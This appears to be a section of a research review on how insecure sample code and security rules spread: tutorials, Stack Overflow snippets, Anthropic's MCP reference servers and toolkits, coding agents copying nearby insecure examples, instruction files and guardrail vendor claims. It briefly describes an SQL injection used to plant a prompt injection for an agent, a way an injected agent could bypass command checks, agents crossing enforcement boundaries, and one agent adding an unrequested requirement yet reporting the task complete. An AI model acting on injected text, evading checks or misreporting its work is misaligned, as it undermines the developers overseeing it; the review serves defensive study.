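Two studies from 2017 are now dated. They cover web and phone software from about a decade ago and predate today's coding assistants, so any copying they found was done by people.

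Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, began by searching Google for six phrases that someone learning PHP, a language for building websites, might type. They read the first five results for each phrase. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six allowed SQL injection, and three allowed cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's code to another visitor's browser.

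The researchers turned the flawed passages into search patterns. Their software broke each passage into its grammatical parts, replaced variable names and text strings with wildcards, and recorded how values passed from one line to the next. A pattern would still match if a developer had renamed the variables, but not if they had added a line in the middle. The researchers ran the patterns on 64,415 PHP projects from GitHub and checked the matches by hand. They found 820 matches, of which 117 were vulnerable.

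For most of the 117 vulnerabilities, the evidence shows only that the code resembles tutorial code. One search pattern, made from an SQL injection flaw, also matched a path traversal flaw, which lets a request reach files outside the permitted folder. The two flaws have the same syntactic structure, but nobody would have copied the second from an SQL tutorial. The evidence of copying is much stronger for eight vulnerabilities that were replicas of code in one tutorial from Google's first page of results. All eight were in projects with three stars or fewer, and the researchers did not check whether anyone was running those projects.

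Unruh and colleagues describe the link between insecure tutorials and vulnerable websites as "substantial, if not causal". They found eight copies in 64,415 projects, about one in 8,000, which is weak support for "substantial". But the number of copies is probably higher, because their search patterns came from only nine tutorials and missed any copy a developer had rearranged.

Vulnerable matches were about as common in projects with four to nine stars (35 in 16,037 projects) as in less popular ones (80 in 42,064), but much rarer in projects with ten or more stars (2 in 6,314). The researchers noticed that the better-known projects mostly used newer database interfaces that resist this kind of injection. If that explains the difference, the safer interfaces protected developers regardless of which tutorial they had read, which is consistent with the enforcement view.

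#### Snippets in Android apps

Fischer and colleagues studied software that developers had already released. They collected the Android posts on Stack Overflow up to March 2016 and extracted 3,834 distinct security-related code snippets. They labelled 1,360 of these by hand and used them to train a classifier, which classified 30% of all the snippets as insecure. Then they searched for the snippets in about 1.3 million free apps from Google's app store.

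The study detected at least one snippet in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had an insecure one. Most of them, 180,388 apps, contained the same insecure snippet, which turns off the check that an encrypted connection leads to the right server. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all the apps studied. The affected apps included 4,243 in the finance category.

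The public could install these apps, so this is good evidence that insecure code of this kind was in working software. It is weaker evidence that the code came from Stack Overflow, because about 198,000 apps matched code from a question and only about 41,000 matched code from an answer. People who ask for help often post code they already have, so the code in both the app and the question may have come from somewhere else, such as a blog or a library.

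The balance between secure and insecure code varied widely by subject:

| Subject of the snippet | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with a shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Hashing (turning data into a short fingerprint) | 14 | 4,012 |

Apps broadly reflected the snippets available on Stack Overflow. Among the hand-labelled snippets, 277 of the 431 on encrypted connections were insecure, compared with 14 of the 392 on hashing. This is encouraging for tutorial writers because it suggests that good samples can spread through the same channels as bad ones.

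### A file server that spread for fifteen years

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one piece of sample code from its earliest known appearance into public projects. The code is a few lines for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. It serves the files in a folder over the web and has a path traversal flaw.

The oldest copy found dates from 2010, on a GitHub service for sharing snippets, where it gathered 543 stars and 204 forks. A developer commented in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and someone replied that they had tested the code and it was safe. The same exchange happened again in 2018.

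By then the code had spread. Mozilla's developer community included it in a document in 2015 and corrected it in 2022. A copy also appeared on Stack Overflow in late 2015, and it was still vulnerable when the researchers wrote their paper. That page had more than 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses also taught the code.

The developers who vouched for the code had probably tested it with a web browser or a standard download tool. These normally tidy up an address before sending it, so the attack fails during the test, but a real attacker can use software that doesn't. Guardrail samples that come with one easily blocked request can mislead developers in the same way. In both cases, developers have seen a test pass, so they can easily dismiss a stranger's warning.

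#### From 40,546 projects to 63 repairs

To find out how many projects were affected, Akhoundali and colleagues built an automated system that worked in stages:

1. It searched GitHub for code containing the snippet's typical keywords and collected 40,546 projects.
2. A program that analyses code without running it marked 8,397 files as possibly vulnerable.
3. The system managed to start 4,489 of these in isolated containers.
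4. It attacked each one, and 1,756 gave up a file that should have been out of reach.

The researchers confirmed that each flaw could be exploited, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance. The total is probably too low. When they manually started 30 popular projects that the system had failed to run, they found that nine were vulnerable.

A test container is still not a production deployment. Of the maintainers who rejected a proposed fix, two said their code was only for development, one used the vulnerable server only for testing, and another had stopped maintaining the project. The researchers reply that attackers on the same network may still reach a development server. That is true, but an attack there would usually do less damage than one on a public website.

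Only 63 of the 464 projects that received full details fixed the flaw (14%). The researchers contacted 31 very popular projects privately, and 13 of them fixed it (42%). The other 433 received a public pull request containing a repair written by GPT-4, and 50 fixed the flaw, most by accepting the request. Two maintainers thought the report was spam. The repair rate for open-source projects in general is probably lower, since the researchers mostly avoided projects that were unpopular or no longer maintained.

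One of the affected repositories belonged to a web development course at a leading American university. Its maintainer confirmed the flaw and corrected the newer course material, but this doesn't fix code that earlier students have already copied.

The dates in the vulnerable projects are also weak evidence of teaching's influence. The number of new cases rose until 2017, soon after the code had appeared on Stack Overflow, and rose again from 2019. Akhoundali and colleagues suggest that a popular free course released that year may have caused the second rise, but say this needs more evidence. GitHub was also growing throughout the period.

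### Anthropic's reference servers

Sample code for AI agents has followed a similar route much faster. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent a set of tools, such as database search. Anthropic published several servers as reference implementations, which show how something can be done but aren't offered as ready for production.

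One MCP server connects agents to SQLite, a small database program. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports an SQL injection flaw in the server. In a system that handles support tickets, an attacker could use the flaw to store a prompt injection for an agent to read later.

People had forked or copied the repository containing Anthropic's SQLite server more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it in May 2025. Trend Micro, which sells security software, says many of the agents with this code are "likely in production", but gives no count of deployments. The repository also contains Anthropic's other archived servers, and a fork copies all of them, so some of the people who made these copies may never have used the SQLite server.

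The code came with a clear notice that it was not for production. When Trend Micro reported the flaw in June 2025, Anthropic replied that the repository was an archived demonstration and the problem was out of scope. That is a reasonable defence, since developers had been warned. But the notice protects users only if developers act on it, and the fork count doesn't show how many did. A later repair to the original wouldn't have fixed existing copies unless their owners had applied it themselves.

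#### A read-only limit with a hole in it

Anthropic's server for Postgres, another database program, is closer to a guardrail sample. It lets an agent read from a database and is supposed to refuse any change. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) calls this read-only guarantee "an important safety guardrail", but a request could use an SQL injection flaw to get around it and change or delete data.

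A security researcher reported the flaw eight days after the first release in November 2024. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a fix in April 2025. It also sent the fix to Zed Industries, a software company with its own version of the server, which released a corrected package the same day. Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the server on 29 May 2025, but it did not update the package that developers install from npm, the main registry for JavaScript.

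In August 2025, after Anthropic had withdrawn its support, people and automated systems were still downloading the uncorrected package about 21,000 times a week. These ongoing downloads are better evidence of continued use than a fork, but they don't show how many people used the package. Automated systems often download a package again each time they build a program, so a few hundred busy projects could account for the whole figure. The downloads also don't show how many of the databases held anything important.

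Supporters of the enforcement view expect fixed limits to hold unless there is a bug, and this limit had one. The kettle shop could have used the server to let its bot look up orders, believing that the bot could never alter them. Datadog recommends also giving the server a read-only database account. The database would then reject an unauthorised change even if the server's check failed, although an attacker could still disrupt other users' queries.

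#### The Git server

In January 2026 the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in Anthropic's reference server for Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code. One flaw let an agent bypass the check meant to confine it to approved repositories. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026), Cyata reported the flaws in June 2025 and Anthropic released fixes that December.

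Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, described the server as "the one developers are expected to copy". That is a reasonable expectation of a reference implementation, but SiliconANGLE doesn't report how often the server was forked, downloaded or deployed. The case shows that an official example had weak limits, but it doesn't show that the weakness spread.

### A default in the official toolkits

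Developers can also take on a flaw by installing a toolkit, because their software then runs the toolkit's code and follows its defaults. A later update to the toolkit can correct the flaw for all of them, whereas each pasted copy of a snippet has to be fixed separately.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security publicised one such default in Anthropic's official MCP toolkits. When an application starts an MCP server on its own machine, the toolkit runs whatever command is listed in the application's configuration. This causes no trouble if the developer has written the command into the program, but if the application fills in the configuration from user input or outside text, an attacker may be able to run any command on the machine.

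OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* estimates the scale at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Applications have the problem OX demonstrated only if they let untrusted input reach the configuration, and a download count doesn't show which ones do.

Some of the coverage made much broader claims. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* told readers that any team using the default connection for an agent was exposed. OX Security's own technical explanation doesn't support this, since it describes a fixed command as the intended use and a user-supplied command as bad practice. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite calls the report worth reading but says its headline covers "a narrower technical finding than a casual reader might assume".

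OX also has direct evidence from production, which the reference-server cases lack. In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers say they ran commands on "six official services of real companies with real paying customers". One was Letta AI, a platform for building agents, where a logged-in user could run commands on the company's production servers. The six cases show that the problem reached working products, but not how common it is, because OX was looking for vulnerable services and doesn't report how many it tried.

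OX Security also examined how other toolkits handle the default. FastMCP and LangChain's MCP adapter, which many developers use instead of Anthropic's own code, pass it on unchanged. This fits the critics' expectation that developers mostly reuse code as they find it. Flowise's developers had recognised the risk and added a layer of protection to their agent-building tool, as supporters of practical guidance recommend. The tool allowed only certain commands, but OX got past the restriction.

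#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined to change the default and told OX's researchers that the behaviour was "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. OX Security adds that Anthropic considers the default secure and says developers are responsible for checking the input.

Anthropic has a point that this part of the toolkit has to run commands, since it exists to start programs, and that a developer who lets strangers choose the command has made a serious mistake. But OX found this mistake in many separate projects, which suggests that the toolkit makes it easy to make. Nothing in the code warns developers against passing a user's text to this function.

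OX proposed that developers define a list of permitted commands for users to choose from, or that the toolkit require a setting explicitly named as allowing unsafe commands. The setting wouldn't block an attack, but developers would have to type the warning into their own code before the risky version would work. That is close to the feedback Yan wants for rules in instruction files. OX sells a product that detects this pattern in customers' code, so it would not lose business if Anthropic kept refusing.

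#### What an update can't repair

Correcting a toolkit may not fix the software built with it. On 20 October 2026 the MCP project published five security notices for its TypeScript toolkit, along with corrected versions. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains that for three of the five flaws, updating has no effect until developers also change their own code or settings. One of the three can send a reply meant for one client to another. Developers who update without reading further will probably assume they have fixed this flaw.

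Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 revision of MCP moves security enforcement from the protocol to the developers who build on it. Kale has built agent systems with MCP for two years, but this is one practitioner's reading. If Kale is right, more developers will need to write their own security checks, and many will look for an example to copy.

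The flaws in Anthropic's reference servers are common in other MCP servers. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used language models to search more than 19,000 open-source server repositories for vulnerabilities. They took a random sample of 2,287 suspected flaws, had another model narrow these to 438, and confirmed 93 by hand. SQL injection was the most common type, followed by remote code execution and path traversal.

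Oliveira and Fiser's estimate that between 600 and 1,650 repositories are exploitable is doubtful. The 93 confirmed cases are 4.1% of the suspected flaws in their sample, but the estimate applies this percentage to the number of repositories. Applying it instead to the roughly 15,000 suspected flaws from which they drew the sample gives about 610 flaws, and one repository can contain several. Oliveira and Fiser also didn't trace where the vulnerable code came from. Programmers were making these mistakes long before MCP existed, so the similarity to Anthropic's samples is not evidence of copying.

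### Coding models that follow nearby examples

A developer who never opens a tutorial may still receive its code from an AI assistant. Akhoundali and colleagues asked several popular chatbots to write a simple file server like the one the researchers had traced. Of 80 programs, 76 had the path traversal flaw. When they asked the chatbots to make those programs secure, 42 of the 80 new versions were still vulnerable. In a separate trial, they asked for a secure server from the start, and 56 of 80 programs were vulnerable.

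The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and other models that are now out of date, so these rates don't describe current assistants. It is also uncertain whether the models reproduced the flaw from memory. The flawed snippet probably appeared many times in their training data, but it is an obvious way to write a file server, so a model could make the same mistake independently.

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and controlled what each one saw. They built 145 tasks from known vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they removed the vulnerable code, described what it should do without mentioning any attack or defence, and had a model write a replacement. They tested whether the new code worked, then ran a real attack to see whether it was safe.

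When six models were given only the file they had to complete, 56.9% of their attempts worked, but only 12.6% both worked and resisted the attack. Another 44.3% of attempts would have passed an ordinary functional test but left the software open to attack.

For 74 of the tasks, the project contained other code with the same weakness. When the researchers also showed three of the models one such example, the share of attempts that worked but were exploitable rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the models could also see code that handled the problem correctly. Adding the same amount of irrelevant code raised the share by only 0.6 points, so the content of the example mattered much more than the extra length.

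Models follow good examples as well. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to write code that reads GIF images. Such code is vulnerable if it accepts an image with a width of zero. When given any of four selections of the project's code that lacked a check for this, the model left the check out every time. When the selection included the project's reader for another image format, which had the check, the model wrote it every time.

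Written advice had a much smaller effect. When Yu and colleagues added a general security reminder to the instructions, the share of working, secure code rose by 1.3 points, but the share of code that worked at all fell by 1.8 points, partly because some programs began to reject harmless input. Showing the models the project's relevant safeguards and the route that untrusted data takes through the code raised the secure share by 12.2 points. Even then, about a quarter of the attempts were secure.

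Coding agents choose what to read, and they mostly look for code that helps them get the feature working. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,305 runs by agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Only 9% of the agents' searches named a security concept. Depending on the agent, they came across the relevant safeguard in 27% to 36% of runs, and an insecure example in 43% to 51% of runs where the project contained one. Agents that saw such an example produced exploitable code more often (in 61.6% of runs, against 48.4%), though other differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap.

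The insecure examples in these tests came from the projects, not from tutorials, and the vulnerabilities were ordinary ones. But once a developer pastes tutorial code into a repository, it becomes another example an assistant may find there. If the kettle shop had pasted in OpenAI's approval sample, which approves every action that pauses for review, an assistant adding a new tool might well copy the automatic approval.

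## Security rules copied into coding-agent instruction files

Developers can try to prevent such mistakes by writing rules for the coding agent in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. They copy much of the text in these files from templates and library documentation, but the one study that checked security rules separately found little word-for-word copying. Most of those security rules work only if the model follows them, because the agent's software has no setting to enforce them.

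### How a written rule reaches the model

Suppose the kettle shop's developers use Claude Code to maintain the refund bot. When a session begins, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md file from the repository's top folder and gives its text to the model along with the developer's request. Other agents do much the same. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* that the AI code editor Cursor puts its rule files at the start of the text the model receives. The rules then work like a system prompt, so they influence the agent but don't block any of its actions.

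Some rules never reach the model because the coding agent doesn't load the file that contains them. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, notes that Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md by default, and had to add a line to CLAUDE.md to import it. If the shop kept its security rules only in AGENTS.md, the version McMillan tested would not have loaded them without that line. Claude Code also reads instruction files in subfolders only when it works in those folders.

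One rule that Yan discusses, "Never run npm publish", forbids the command that uploads a package to the npm registry. A developer can enforce it with a deny rule in Claude Code's permission settings. The software then checks each command before it runs and blocks that one, regardless of the model's output.

The rule "Never commit secrets" forbids saving passwords or keys in the repository's history. Claude Code's built-in controls can recognise commands and file paths, but they can't check whether a commit contains a key. Blocking every commit would stop the agent from saving ordinary work. The developer therefore has to add another tool, such as a secret scanner, which searches the files for text that looks like a key before each commit.

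A small change in wording can make a rule impossible to enforce with a setting. If the developer writes "run npm publish only when cutting a release", a permission rule can block the command every time or require a person's approval every time, but it can't detect whether a release is due.

Deny rules have gaps too. A rule that matches a command may miss a script that runs the same command, and Yan cites evidence that the command blocklists supplied with coding agents are often fragile. Written rules do affect agents' behavior. In research that Yan cites, removing one sentence about the limits of an agent's task raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%.

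### How common security content is

Estimates of how often instruction files mention security range from 2% to 36%, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

| Study | What the researchers labelled | Share about security |
|---|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 332 files for three coding agents | 14.8% of files |
| Shanto and colleagues | 3,387 files in four formats | 21.5% to 36.3% of files, depending on the format |
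| Jiang and Nam | Cursor rules in 401 repositories | 34% of repositories, 2% of lines |
| Sun and colleagues | 65 Cursor rule files | 4.4% of labelled passages |

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. They labelled a random sample of 332 by hand and gave 14.8% of them, about 49 files, the security label. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 19%. By comparison, 75.9% of the sample had instructions about testing. The security label covers descriptions of a system's security design, such as which users can reach which services, as well as rules for the agent.

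Sun and colleagues collected 12,110 .cursorrules files but labelled only 65 rule files, 14 of them in Cursor's newer .mdc format. Their 4.4% is a share of passages, so it can't be compared with the 14.8%. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) found security content in about a third of repositories but in only one line in fifty. Many projects evidently mention security only briefly.

The newest study, *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026), found higher rates, with sections on security or secrets in 29.9% of CLAUDE.md files and 36.3% of AGENTS.md files. Developers may be adding more of this material, since the recorded edits include 116 new security headings and 18 deleted ones. But the two research teams used different categories, so the gap between 14.8% and 29.9% isn't a reliable measure of growth.

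Much of this content concerns the code the agent writes rather than what the agent may do. Sun and colleagues quote a rule to use prepared statements against SQL injection, which is specific enough to follow. Another entry, "Security best practices are followed", gives the model almost nothing to act on. A few files create risks by including links to private workspaces or the folder layout of someone's computer. One lists "banana" as the default key for signing login tokens.

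### What developers copy

Jiang and Nam counted exactly duplicated lines across their 401 repositories and found 19,917, or 28.7% of all lines. Repositories had about 50 duplicated lines on average, with a standard deviation of 164, so a small number of them account for much of the duplication. Among repositories that were not complete copies of others, the average duplication rate was 16.3%.

The researchers traced some of the lines by hand. One project had copied "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from that library's own repository. The line "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication" appeared in another project and in others similar to it. Developers also took rules from awesome-cursorrules, a community collection of templates. A few files contained chatty remarks probably left by a language model. Copying from a library's own documentation is often sensible, because its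 maintainers know which version works.

Yan looked for copies among 870 security rules from CLAUDE.md files. Even after ignoring differences in capitalization, formatting, web addresses, names and numbers, Yan found only 17 extra copies, about 2% of the rules. The most common rule appeared four times.

These results are compatible because the Cursor figure covers every kind of line. Only 2% of those lines concern security, so even if developers had copied all of them, security lines would make up only about 7% of the duplicates (2 ÷ 28.7). The overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how often developers copy security rules, and Jiang and Nam don't report a separate rate for them.

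The counting methods may also differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Yan counted only the copies after a rule's first appearance, while Jiang and Nam don't specify whether they counted the first appearance too. If Yan had included it, the count would have risen from 17 to at most 34, or about 4% of the rules.

The samples also differed greatly. Jiang and Nam studied fairly popular projects, with an average of 7,064 stars, and included every Cursor rule file in each one, including 56 from one repository. Yan took a single CLAUDE.md file from each repository, and 58% of the repositories had no stars. Cursor users also had well-known template collections, which may have led them to copy more than Claude Code users did.

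Neither method can detect a reworded rule. "Never commit secrets" and "Keep API keys out of the repository" give nearly the same advice but share no words. If a thousand developers ask a coding agent to draft their instruction files, they may get the same few security rules in hundreds of wordings. Yan's low count would be consistent with this, but also with developers thinking up their own rules. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to group rules by meaning and trace the earliest examples, as Akhoundali and colleagues did for program code.

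#### What happens to the copies

As with copied code, correcting the original rule leaves the copies unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that 67.3% of .cursorrules files had never changed since they were created. Most were in small projects with one maintainer. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, who excluded repositories with fewer than five stars, found more upkeep. Depending on the agent, 59% to 67% of the files they studied had changed in more than one commit.

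Many projects also keep several instruction files for different agents. Among the more popular repositories Shanto and colleagues examined, 42.2% of those with any instruction file had files in at least two formats. They compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and found that 62 (16.1%) gave guidance that would lead agents to behave differently. Some of these differences may be deliberate, since about half of the 386 pairs covered different parts of a repository. But if the shop's developers add a rule about customer records to one file and forget the other, an agent that reads only the second file will work without the rule.

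### How many rules have a matching control

People who hold the enforcement view care less about where a rule came from than about whether the software can apply it. Yan's study measures whether Claude Code can apply such rules.

1. Yan used GitHub's code search to find public CLAUDE.md files and kept 481 of them, one per repository.
2. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences that contained words such as "must", "never" or "only".
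3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, classified 870 of these as security rules. It judged that 144 of the 870 had a matching built-in control.
4. Two security practitioners labelled 180 of the extracted passages without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The sample had 60 passages that the model considered unrelated to security, 60 security rules without a match and 60 with one.

A control matched a rule only if it worked without extra code and covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and whose approval the rule required. The two practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules both considered security-related. Yan resolved the other cases by checking them against a fixed list of Claude Code's controls.

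| Standard | Rules with a matching control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's judgement | 16.6% | 12.5% to 21.4% |
| One practitioner, loose standard | 14.3% | 7.6% to 23.4% |
| Both practitioners, strict standard | 4.4% | 2.6% to 6.7% |

The earlier range of about 4% to 16% covers these standards, and Yan treats the strict estimate as the main result. It is much lower than the model's figure partly because Yan told the model to count doubtful cases as matches. Only about 35% of the model's 144 matches met the strict standard, or an estimated 50.4. The model also missed about a third of the real security rules. Correcting for this gives about 1,157 security rules in the 4,661 passages, so the strict estimate is 50.4 ÷ 1,157, or about 4.4%.

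The loose standard accepts a control that can target the right command, file path or website, even if it can't express the rest of the rule. It is arguably the better guide to how much the settings can help. For example, the rule about publishing only for a release has no match under the strict standard, but asking a person before every npm publish would be a good safeguard and a minor nuisance, because most projects don't release new versions many times a day. Even by the loose standard, about six in seven security rules have no matching control in Claude Code's settings.

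Developers can't identify the enforceable rules by their wording. The model matched a control to 23% of rules whose first rule word was "never", 19% for "do not" and 7% for "must", but these estimates are so uncertain that the order may be due to chance. A rule's subject may be a better clue. The model matched 31.5% of rules on destructive commands but only 5.6% of rules on personal data. This gap is consistent with the difficulty of recognising personal data, but the model and a human annotator often disagreed about a rule's subject.

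#### Rules enforced elsewhere

A rule without a matching control may still be enforced in another way, such as by a secret scanner, a script that checks each of the agent's actions, or automated tests on every proposed change. Yan looked only at CLAUDE.md files and Claude Code's documentation, so would have missed these safeguards. Yan also didn't check whether developers had turned on the controls that do match. The 4.4% is therefore the share of rules that a built-in setting could fully enforce, and the share actually enforced could be higher or lower.

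Extra code might cover many of the remaining rules. The language model put 446 of the 870, about half, in this group, but nobody checked that classification.

The sample is also limited, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance, and Yan kept only files that were mostly in English. The extraction program found 63 of the 95 security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full. It missed many that developers had written as plain statements, and these may have matching controls more or less often than the rest. When Yan repeated the automated part of the study on the CLAUDE.md files from *Agent READMEs*, the model found matches for 25.1% of security rules, compared with 16.6% in the main sample. No one checked those labels by hand. Yan's results apply only to Claude Code as of August 2026.

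### Tests of advice on writing the files

Most security rules work only if the model follows them, so it matters whether advice on writing them is effective. Guides commonly recommend keeping the file short and putting important instructions where they are likely to affect the model's output. Developers also worry that a second instruction file might contradict the first.

McMillan tested this advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction file required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". One session could produce more than 20 functions. Without the file, the agent never added the comment. With the file, compliance was about 60% to 68% in the main tests, regardless of how the file was structured.

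| What McMillan varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file; two files; two files plus more in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Second file without or with a contradicting rule | 63.7%, 64.1% |

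None of these differences was statistically significant. The data are evidence that length and contradictions have no effect within the tested range. For position and the number of files, the data can't rule out an effect of up to about six percentage points. Moving security rules to the top of a 250-line file is probably a waste of developers' time.

The task made a much bigger difference. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function in a session. McMillan hadn't set out to test this pattern and noticed it only during the analysis, so the finding needs replicating. The agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction in about 10% of sessions with the file. It still left the comment out of 28% of the functions in those sessions, so an agent's work needs checking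 even when it says it has understood a rule.

These percentages don't apply directly to security rules, because leaving out a comment harms nobody and a model may take more care with a rule against deleting customer records. McMillan also used models that Anthropic has since replaced. But the agent failed to follow a very simple instruction about a third of the time, which is a good reason not to assume it will follow a harder one.

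#### Whether the files help at all

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested the more basic advice to have an instruction file at all in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026). They ran four combinations of coding agent and model on 300 programming tasks from an established benchmark and 138 new ones from less popular projects. The agents worked either without a file or with one generated by a language model. For the new tasks, they were also tested with the file the project's developers had written.

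Neither kind of file had a statistically significant effect on how many tasks the agents completed. On the new tasks, generated files lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points and developers' files raised it by 2.4. Agents did significantly better with developers' files than with generated ones. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% or more, because the agents did more exploring and testing.

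Gloaguen and colleagues measured only whether the finished code passed its tests, so their results aren't evidence against security rules. Following a rule never to touch the payment system, for example, wouldn't have improved an agent's score. They also report that agents followed the instructions well. They recommend leaving out overviews of the repository and including only requirements that the agent couldn't find in the project's ordinary documentation. That would allow a specific security rule but probably not a reminder to follow best practices.

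Yan cites this study and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) as evidence that instruction files don't consistently improve task success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's guide to running such agents, recommends measuring the effect of these files and lists both studies as null or conflicting results.

There is some evidence that a written rule can change an agent's behavior. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined two projects that added a rule to indent code by four spaces. The share of the agent's lines that broke the rule fell from 60.8% to 11.0% in one project and from 20.2% to 7.6% in the other. Two cases are too few to rule out the possibility that some other change in the projects at the same time caused the drops.

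#### A test with security rules

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) is the most direct test of a security file. It tested four coding agents with and without a 278-word set of rules written by the author, who published the design before the first run. The agents ran in a closed container without permission prompts. None of them wrote any real bugs of the kind the author checked for, even without the file, so the experiment couldn't show whether the rules help. A fair test would need tasks on which agents without the file sometimes write such bugs.

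The author also compared the file with an enforcement gate, a boundary imposed by software. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross the boundary five times, three without the rules file and two with it. These numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction. In one run with the file, an agent added a requirement nobody had asked for and reported the task complete. The work passed the agent's own tests but failed most of the author's hidden tests.

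### Turning written rules into checks

Developers can convert the rules into code that checks the agent's work, rather than looking for better wording. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this conversion.

1. It splits the instruction file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that a testing rule for one part of the project doesn't spread to the rest.
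2. A language model rewrites each rule as a complete sentence and sorts it by what a check would have to examine.
3. A coding agent writes the check. A check can intercept a command, search the code for a forbidden pattern or examine how parts of the program depend on one another.
4. When the agent breaks a rule, the system tells it which one, so that it can correct the work.

Sharma gives an example based on the instruction file for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, which forbids the command "npm run compile". If an agent tries to run it, ContextCov blocks the command and directs the agent to the approved method, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model following the rule.

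On 300 programming tasks from 12 repositories, agents complied with 88.3% of the rules when they had these checks, 67.0% when they had only the written instructions, and 50.3% when a language model reviewed their work and gave feedback instead. Sharma reports that the checks didn't make the agents worse at completing the tasks, and that feedback from the checks cost less than a third as much as the model's reviews.

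Many of Sharma's examples are rules about style, tools and code structure, so the results may not hold for security rules. Some rules also require judgement to check. ContextCov uses a language model to assess compliance with a rule that one component must not use another's stored data, and it issues a warning without blocking anything. A rule against logging personal data would probably need similar treatment.

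The checks can also be wrong, since language models interpret the rules and write the code. A developer should read each check and try it on both an allowed action and a forbidden one, as in Claude Code Expert's lesson. ContextCov is designed to catch agents that forget or overlook instructions, not to stop attackers. It intercepts a command by putting a substitute where the system normally looks for the real program. An agent acting on a prompt injection might get around this by calling the real program by its full file path, so the shop would still need a sandbox and narrow permissions.

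## Whether the claimed success rates hold up

Guardrail vendors often advertise success rates of around 90% or more. Outside researchers tend to find lower rates, or find that a guardrail catches most attacks only by also blocking many harmless inputs. Some guardrails stop most attacks in a test, but how much they help depends on how hard the attacker tries and how many false alarms the developer can accept.

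### What four vendors publish

Amazon Web Services (AWS) advertises on its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, that its filters help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. The same figure appears in its March 2025 announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025). The product page gives no test data or false-alarm rate, and "up to" suggests that 88% was the best of several results. The page also advertises "up to 99% accuracy", but for a separate feature that checks whether a model's answers are factually correct. A developer who skims the page could easily mistake that figure for the share of attacks blocked.

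Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* advertises a "PINT score" of 97.7% and a false-alarm rate of 0.16% for Lakera Guard, a detector the company sells. Lakera built the PINT benchmark from 3,007 English inputs, including attacks, ordinary chats, documents and harmless text that resembles an attack. The score covers attacks and harmless inputs together, so it isn't the share of attacks that Guard catches. Lakera keeps the inputs private so that vendors can't train on them, and says it doesn't train Guard on them either.

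Lakera doesn't give a source for the 0.16% figure. In a 2025 product announcement, it credited false-alarm rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%" to tuning the detector on each customer's own data. If the 0.16% was also measured after such tuning, a new customer shouldn't expect that rate on the first day.

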